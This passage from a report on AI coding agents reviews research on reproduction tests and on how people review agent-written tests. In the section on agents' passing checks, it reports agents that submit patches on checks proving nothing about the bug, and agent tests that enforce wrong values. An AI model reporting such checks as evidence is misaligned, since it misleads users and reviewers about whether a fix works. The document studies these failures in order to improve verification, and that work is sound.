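The method selects the test with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the one that executes more of the code. The idea is that a test that passes with several different fixes probably checks the reported behaviour rather than a detail of one fix.

For the discount, suppose that the first candidate applies the cap correctly, the second starts it at 400 dollars, and the third gives no discount above 300 dollars:

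| Test | Original code | Correct cap | Cap from 400 | No discount above 300 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `discount(400) == 30` | fails | passes | passes | fails | 2 |
| `discount(350) == 30` | fails | passes | fails | fails | 1 |
| `discount(400) == 0` | fails | fails | fails | passes | 1 |
| `discount(400) == 40` | passes | fails | fails | fails | 0 |

The method picks a correct test here, although only one of the three fixes is right. It would pick an incorrect test if two of the fixes had removed the discount above 300 dollars, because `discount(400) == 0` would then score 2 and both correct tests would score at most 1. This could realistically happen, since models often share misreadings.

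The score also favours lenient tests. The test of a 350-dollar order is better because it rejects the fix that starts the cap too late, but rejecting that fix gives it a lower score than the other test. Choosing the more lenient test doesn't affect the result on SWT-Bench, because both tests fail on the original code and pass with the correct fix. It would matter to a programmer who wanted to use the test to judge patches.

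Selection added 8.0 points with GPT-5-mini, 4.4 with GPT-5 and 2.4 with Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus, at least one of the six tests was correct for 89 percent of the issues, but the method selected a correct one for only 81 percent.

### What agents' passing checks prove

Unlike these systems, which are designed to write reproduction tests, an agent asked to fix a bug decides for itself what to check. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured how much such an agent's passing checks prove. Xu and Wu ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 issues, twice under each of three experimental conditions, and obtained 643 completed runs. Half the issues came from SWE-bench Verified and half from a collection of issues filed after the model's training data ended.

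The researchers recorded all 3,730 checks that the agent ran after its first edit to the program, such as runs of the project's tests or of scripts it had written. For each check, they saved the state of all files at the time and separated the test files from the changes to the program. They then reran the check on the original code, the agent's version and the developers' fix, adding only the test files each time. Without this separation, a test that used a new function from the agent's patch would fail on the original code only because the function was missing.

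Of the 3,730 checks, 797 had not passed on the agent's version, 15 gave unstable results, and 370 could not be compared, for instance because of import errors. That left 2,548 passing checks:

| Original code | Agent's version | Developers' fix | Checks | Example for `discount` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | passes | 1,007 | `discount(400) == 30` |
| fails | passes | fails | 370 | `discount(400) == 0`, with a patch that ends the discount at 300 dollars |
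| passes | passes | passes | 1,141 | `discount(200) == 20` |
| passes | passes | fails | 30 | `discount(400) == 40`, with a patch that leaves the fault in place |

The 1,171 checks that also passed on the original code, 46.0 percent of the total, would have passed whether or not the agent had fixed the bug. Many were still worth running, since the older tests are supposed to pass both before and after a fix.

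More worryingly, in 23.8 percent of the runs without any intervention, the agent submitted a patch after collecting passing checks, none of which could distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code. The user would read that the tests pass, but all of them would also have passed before the agent changed anything.

Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the original code, 26.9 percent also failed on the developers' fix. Some probably tested details of the agent's patch. Others may have been reasonable, because an issue can have several valid fixes and the developers' fix can be incomplete.

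### Telling the agent what its check would have done before

The three conditions tested whether an agent improves when it learns that a check proves nothing about the bug. In one condition, a program reran each new passing check on the original code and reported the result to the agent. In another, the agent received a general reminder of similar length that a passing check may cover only part of the issue. In the third, the agent received no message.

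| | No message | Reminder | Result on original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with no discriminating check among the passing ones | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with at least one discriminating check | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Issues solved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, feedback from the original code reduced the share of attempts that ended without discriminating evidence by 7.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The effect is probably real but may be too small to be useful, since the researchers had decided before the experiment that the smallest effect that would matter was 10 points. The reruns were quick, taking a median of 11 seconds each.

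The reminder raised the share of issues solved by only 0.5 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.7. Perhaps many of the agents that went back and wrote a better test found that their patch was already right. In that case, the better test still gives the user a reason to believe the patch.

Xu and Wu repeated the experiment twice on 20 of the issues. When the agent program required a plan and a separate verification phase, only 8.3 percent of the runs that received no messages ended without discriminating evidence, compared with 18.9 percent for the same issues in the main experiment, which left little room for improvement. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the figure was 40.5 percent. The reminder alone reduced it by 7.5 points, and adding the result from the original code had no detectable further benefit. Twenty issues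 are too few to be conclusive, but a reminder adds almost no overhead and seems worth including in an agent's instructions.

Other experiments found modest gains in repair when the agent received a finished reproduction test. With tests from ReProAgent in its prompt, SWE-agent solved 327 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 317 without them. Agentless, a repair system that used the tests to filter its patches, improved from 188 to 201. Zhang and colleagues built a simple repair loop that tried again when its patch failed the test. Across two benchmarks, it solved 346 of 800 issues, compared with 293 without the test, but the loop had up to five attempts and the version without the test had only one.

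### Running the older tests

The reproduction test covers only the reported problem. Suppose the agent fixes the discount by returning 30 for every order of 100 dollars or more. The test of a 400-dollar order passes, but a 200-dollar order now gets 30 dollars off instead of 20. An older test, `discount(200) == 20`, catches this error, although it could not have revealed the missing cap.

In a small project, the agent can run every test. Large projects have thousands of tests, and agents have not always chosen well among them. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) examined five repair agents that used models from 2024. AutoCodeRover ran all the existing tests by default. Agentless selected some of them, and in 45 percent of cases its selection included a test file that the benchmark uses to check whether a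 fix broke anything else. MASAI included such a file in 4 percent of cases.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose a small set of tests from a full suite. A language model reads the issue and names the functions that probably contain the fault, then picks test files that are likely to use them. The system records which lines of those functions each test executes. It repeatedly adds the tests that cover the most lines, until further tests add no coverage. The resulting sets were on average more than a thousand times smaller than the full suites, and three repair systems that used them solved 8 to 13 percent more issues than before.

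The small sets executed only 71 percent of the faulty lines that the full suites reached, so they are suitable for quick checks while the agent works, but the full suite should still run once at the end. If an older test then fails, the fix may be wrong, or the test may be a fault-enforcing one that recorded the incorrect output, 40, as the expected result.

### Tests that accept a partial fix

A reproduction test can be correct and still pass with a wrong fix. Because `discount(400) == 30` checks a single order, it passes even if the function applies the cap only from 400 dollars up or treats the reported order as a special case.

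The test may also cover only one symptom, because the bookkeeper reported only what was visible on the invoice. If the shop's refund program contains its own copy of the uncapped formula, a 400-dollar order will still cause a wrong refund after the agent fixes `discount`. Before writing the test, the agent should search the project for other places where the same mistake could occur.

Ceka and colleagues found that SWE-agent's patch passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the official tests in 17 to 26 percent of the tasks it patched. The rate was 4 to 5 percent for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure.

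Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how well newer models' reproduction tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches from coding agents for 619 issues, using the official tests to decide which were correct. They then ran each model's tests for an issue on all of that issue's patches.

| Model | Issues reproduced | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no mistake at all |
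|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a very strict measure because an issue has about 133 patches on average. Tests that classified each patch correctly 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, would classify all of them correctly for only about a quarter of the issues. The researchers had also removed issues that most models could reproduce easily.

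The third column is more troubling for everyday use, because GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches. Wrongly rejecting a patch may lead an agent to break working code, as a wrong test from a separate testing agent can.

One test, for the web server Caddy, accepted some incorrect patches and rejected some correct ones. The bug was that the server failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't. It rejected 66 percent of the incorrect patches and accepted 49 percent of the correct ones. The issue doesn't mention the order, so it is debatable whether the test or the official judgement was wrong about it. The issue doesn't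 mention an empty setting either, so the test had no basis for requiring an error.

### New features have no faulty behaviour to reproduce

The first failure means much less when the agent is adding something new. Before `discount` exists, every test of it fails with an import error, including the correct test that expects 30, the fault-enforcing test that expects 40, and the test that only checks that the result is a number. These failures don't help to tell the tests apart, but writing the tests first still prevents the agent from copying expected values from the code it is about to write.

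The agent can make the failures informative by building the function in steps. It first writes a version that returns 0 for every order. The test of a 99-dollar order now passes, and the tests of 100- and 400-dollar orders fail because the returned value is wrong. The agent then adds the 10 percent discount without the cap. Now the 100-dollar test should pass, and the 400-dollar test should fail with 40 where it expects 30, as in the bookkeeper's case. A test that passes before the agent has written the behavior it is meant to check is weak or wrong.

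In effect, the agent creates a faulty version of the code for each requirement and checks that at least one test fails on it. The method depends on a complete list of requirements. If the agent overlooks the cap, it won't check its tests against a version without one. Its actual code will lack the cap, all its tests will pass, and it will treat the work as finished.

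## Human review of agent-written tests

Someone who knows the shop's discount rule could find the missing cap by reading one line of the agent's tests, `assert discount(400) == 40`, but a reviewer could also miss the error and approve the line. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, recommends checking expected outputs against specifications or with developers, because assertions can agree with faulty code.

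### What a person can add

A person may know things that are in neither the code nor the request. Suppose the shop's owner introduced the cap because large orders earn the shop very little. The owner can then say that two 400-dollar items in one order should get 30 dollars off in total, even though the request doesn't mention items. The owner would also notice a mistake in the request, such as a mistyped cap.

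Many reviewers don't have this knowledge. A programmer who joined the project last month may know only what the request says, which the agent also knew. That programmer, like a second agent, can still catch a misreading but can't supply a missing rule. Questions about what the shop wants should go to the owner or the bookkeeper, who may not read Python.

### Why the wrong test looks right

Suppose a reviewer read the request an hour ago and remembers it as "10 percent off from 100 dollars", without the cap. They see `assert discount(400) == 40`, work out that 10 percent of 400 is 40, and move on. The code returns `total / 10` and the test passes, which seems to confirm the number, but the code and the test leave out the cap too.

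The correct assertion, `discount(400) == 30`, would have looked more suspicious. A reviewer who has forgotten the cap will notice that 30 isn't 10 percent of 400, and will probably go back to the request and find the cap there. If the expected value is 40, they have no reason to check the request.

### Predicting the values before reading the tests

A reviewer can guard against this by working out the expected values before looking at the agent's:

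1. Read the original request, not the agent's summary of it.
2. Choose a few inputs, including some at and around every limit, and write down the results that the request calls for.
3. Compare these predictions with the assertions, and note any input that no test covers.
4. Look for mocks that replace the code under test, and for changes to existing tests.
5. Read the implementation.

Suppose the agent has tested orders of 99, 100 and 400 dollars:

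| Order | Reviewer's prediction | Agent's assertion | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 dollars | 0 | `discount(99) == 0` | Nothing |
| 100 dollars | 10 | `discount(100) == 10` | Nothing |
| 300 dollars | 30 | None | Ask for a test |
| 400 dollars | 30 | `discount(400) == 40` | Reread the rule, then correct the test and the code |

The second step matters most because predicting a discount requires the reviewer to apply the whole rule, while checking an existing number requires only the part of the rule that produces it. The reviewer reads the implementation last because a person who traces `total / 10` can adopt its wrong answer, as language models do.

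In the fourth step, a new expected value in an existing test needs a justification from the request.

### Experiments with tests that people wrote

Most research on reviewing tests concerns human-written code. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini (2018) examined how developers reviewed tests in three large open-source projects, using more than 300,000 code reviews and interviews with 12 developers. Test files were as likely to contain defects as the program's own files, but reviewers discussed them much less. When a change contained both kinds of file, reviewers were about half as likely to discuss the test files, according to slides by co-author Bacchelli (2022). The interviewed developers said they lacked context when reading tests, found it hard to move between a test and the code it covers, and were short of time.

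In a later experiment, *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reading order makes a difference. They had 92 participants, most of them professional developers, review changes to a small Java game. The researchers had planted faults in both the program and its tests, such as a wrong boundary check. Some participants saw the tests first and others saw the program first, but both groups could switch freely between the two.

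| Shown first | Bugs found in tests | Bugs found in the program | Maintainability problems found in the program | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40% | 28% | 8% | 7 min 11 s |
| Program | 17% | 33% | 21% | 6 min 27 s |

Participants who started with the tests found more than twice the share of test bugs that the other participants found, though they still missed 60 percent. They found fewer maintainability problems, such as misleading names, in the program. The differences in program bugs found and time taken were not statistically significant.

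In a survey of 103 developers by Spadini and colleagues, 18 percent said they always or almost always started code reviews with the tests, and 40 percent said they never or almost never did. Some thought tests were less important, and others followed the order of files in their review tool. In an earlier study that Bacchelli cites, reviewers started with the first file on the page in more than half of the reviews, so a tool that lists tests first could lead more reviewers to start with them without having to remember to.

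Developers who liked reading tests before the implementation said that tests explain what the code is supposed to do. Relying on agent-written tests for that explanation is risky. A reviewer who learns the discount rule from `discount(400) == 40` won't know that the discount is capped, so the faulty function will look correct. The reviewer can still read the tests before the implementation, but needs to read the request first.

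Automatic test runs may have reduced the attention reviewers give to tests. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the 2018 study on six large GitHub projects, including pandas and TensorFlow. They compared reviews from before and after each project adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run a project's tests on every proposed change. Before the switch, reviewers divided their comments fairly evenly between tests and other code. The median amount of discussion about tests fell to zero afterward.

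The projects changed in other ways over those years, so the service may not be the only cause. But a reviewer could plausibly skip a test because it has just passed.

### How well programmers judge assertions

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026). In it, 86 Python programmers read short functions with descriptions and judged whether a given assertion was correct for each function. The assertions were postconditions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for the earlier study by Endres and colleagues. The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

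The participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do better.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion mentioned sorting, membership in both lists and counting, so it seemed to cover everything. But for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it rejected the right answer, [1], and required [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one accepted it. For another function the pattern was reversed, and most participants rejected the correct assertion. Each figure is based on only about a dozen answers.

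Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer with the participants' overall accuracy would approve about 5 of the wrong ones and reject about 23 of the 90 correct ones. Of the roughly 72 approved assertions, 7 percent would be wrong, down from 10 percent before the review. In practice, the reviewer might do better by discussing doubtful cases, or worse because people who expect few mistakes may look less carefully.

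Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97 seconds. In a follow-up, 10 developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example for which it would give the wrong result. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Both results support the procedure's second step, because predicting a value requires working through an example.

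Kaufman and Murali added comments describing some of the assertions, but even accurate comments brought no significant improvement over having none. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required led to lower accuracy than complete ones, and made participants more confident than they were without a comment. An agent's note that a test "checks the 10 percent discount on large orders" sounds right but is similarly incomplete, because it omits the cap, which a quotation from the request would include.

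Two differences make it hard to apply these results to `discount`. First, the researchers told participants to assume that the function was correct, so comparing the assertion with the code could reveal a mistake. If the code has the same fault as the assertion, this comparison makes the wrong assertion seem more plausible. Second, postconditions describe every possible output, so an assertion about one order is easier to understand. The odds of a correct judgement were also about twice as high for assertions that contained an arithmetic equality, although this result was exploratory.

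### Who reviews agents' work now

Many projects have no record of anyone reviewing an agent's tests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) looked for review comments on 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in popular GitHub projects.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
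| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

People took part in the recorded review of only 15.9 percent of the pull requests. This figure comes from the paper's counts because one of the percentages in its text is wrong.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing the two kinds about equally often. Of the agents' pull requests, 30.1 percent had a recorded review with human participation, compared with 30.8 percent of the humans'. But in these projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2 percent on human pull requests.

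The comments don't show whether anybody caught a wrong assertion. A maintainer may check the discount on a 400-dollar order, find it correct and merge the change without writing anything. Another may write "looks good to me" after ten seconds, a comment that Duma and colleagues count as human review. Researchers can measure how many wrong assertions reviewers catch only if they know which ones are wrong, as they did in the two experiments with planted or known mistakes. Neither experiment used complete test files that an agent had written for a real project.

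Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-generated code. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Respondents gave agents more freedom in testing than in any other activity, with 53 percent letting them test largely independently. Many developers are therefore leaving the choice of expected values to the agent. The sample was not random, and the answers were self-reported.

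### Stated caution and actual decisions

Reviewers say they trust tests less when an AI system wrote the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked a pull request enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41.0 percent chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 28.5 percent chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 23.8 percent chose tests and 55.2 percent chose their own reasoning.

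The same respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests for AI-written changes (65 percent) than for human-written ones (52 percent). A test can help a reviewer investigate a change without being sufficient reason to approve it. Some respondents described generated tests as shallow or misleading. Rahman and colleagues add that such a test may repeat a wrong assumption in the patch, as `discount(400) == 40` does.

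Reviewers may not act on this caution. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The researchers labelled some revisions as human-written and others as AI-written, but found no supported effect of the label on decisions. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The experiment doesn't contradict the survey, because judging a single revision is a narrower task than reviewing a whole pull request. Still, making changes smaller and simpler seems more likely to help than relying on reviewers to be wary of an "AI" label.

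### Approving a few examples

An agent could spare the reviewer the test file and ask about a few examples instead. For the discount function, it could send this to the bookkeeper:

| Order | Discount | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 99 dollars | 0 dollars | |
| 100 dollars | 10 dollars | |
| 400 dollars | 40 dollars | |

The bookkeeper can answer in seconds without knowing Python or understanding mocks. A "no" on the last line identifies the fault before anyone reads the code. The approved examples can then become tests that the agent may not change without permission.

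This follows a wider proposal, described by Kaufman and Murali, that developers review small items such as tests or assertions instead of whole implementations. Their results are also a warning, because the proposal works only if people can tell when such an item is wrong. Single examples are probably easier to judge than postconditions, but the bookkeeper may also be thinking of the 10 percent and approve the 40.

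The agent can reduce this risk by leaving the middle column empty and asking, "What discount should a 400-dollar order get?" The bookkeeper has to work out the answer without seeing the agent's. If the bookkeeper answers 30 and the function returns 40, the disagreement is obvious. This takes slightly more effort per example, so it suits a handful of important values better than a list of fifty.

The choice of examples matters more than their number. An agent that has overlooked the cap might ask about orders of 50, 100 and 200 dollars, receive three correct answers and report that the shop has approved the rule. A reviewer should ask for at least one very large value and one very small one, even if the agent doesn't propose them. Fang and colleagues' method for choosing questions can also suggest examples, such as an order of two 400-dollar items.

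Even well-chosen examples leave some faults undetected. The bookkeeper can approve 30 dollars for a 400-dollar order without learning that the function has a special case for that order, or that the test replaces `discount` with a mock. Someone who can read code still has to do the last two steps of the procedure.

### Which tests deserve attention

Careful participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment needed about two minutes per assertion. At that rate, a reviewer would need more than three hours to check 100 assertions. Few will spend that long, so most have to choose which assertions to check.

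Reviewers should first check tests that encode a business decision, especially one involving money, access rights or data deletion. An example is the expected discount on a 400-dollar order, where a wrong value would not cause a visible error. A test that `discount("abc")` raises an error matters less, because a failure there would probably be noticeable.

Changed expected values are also worth reading, and quick to review because the old and new numbers appear side by side. But a reviewer who looks only at changed tests will miss most of what agents contribute. Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size in the same projects and found that those with agent involvement had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests, and lower odds of modifying or deleting them.

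Reviewers can spend little time on each loose test, because loose tests can't enforce a wrong amount. Checking whether any other test covers the amount is more useful. A test also needs less scrutiny if it failed on the old code with exactly the numbers in a bug report, because its expected value comes from outside the agent's work.

The person who gave the agent the task can do part of the review. They know the request best and can predict the values the tests should expect before asking a colleague for a review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers were more willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond an automatic test run, and a person who would take responsibility for it after the merge.

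A project should also record which values somebody has checked. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues suggest that review tools could distinguish tests that an agent merely generated from those whose expected results someone has verified independently. A comment would be enough to start with:

```python
# Expected value confirmed by the shop's owner, 3 December 2026
assert discount(400) == 30
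```

The next reviewer can then focus on the tests that lack such a comment. If this test later fails, an agent also has a reason to suspect the code before the test.
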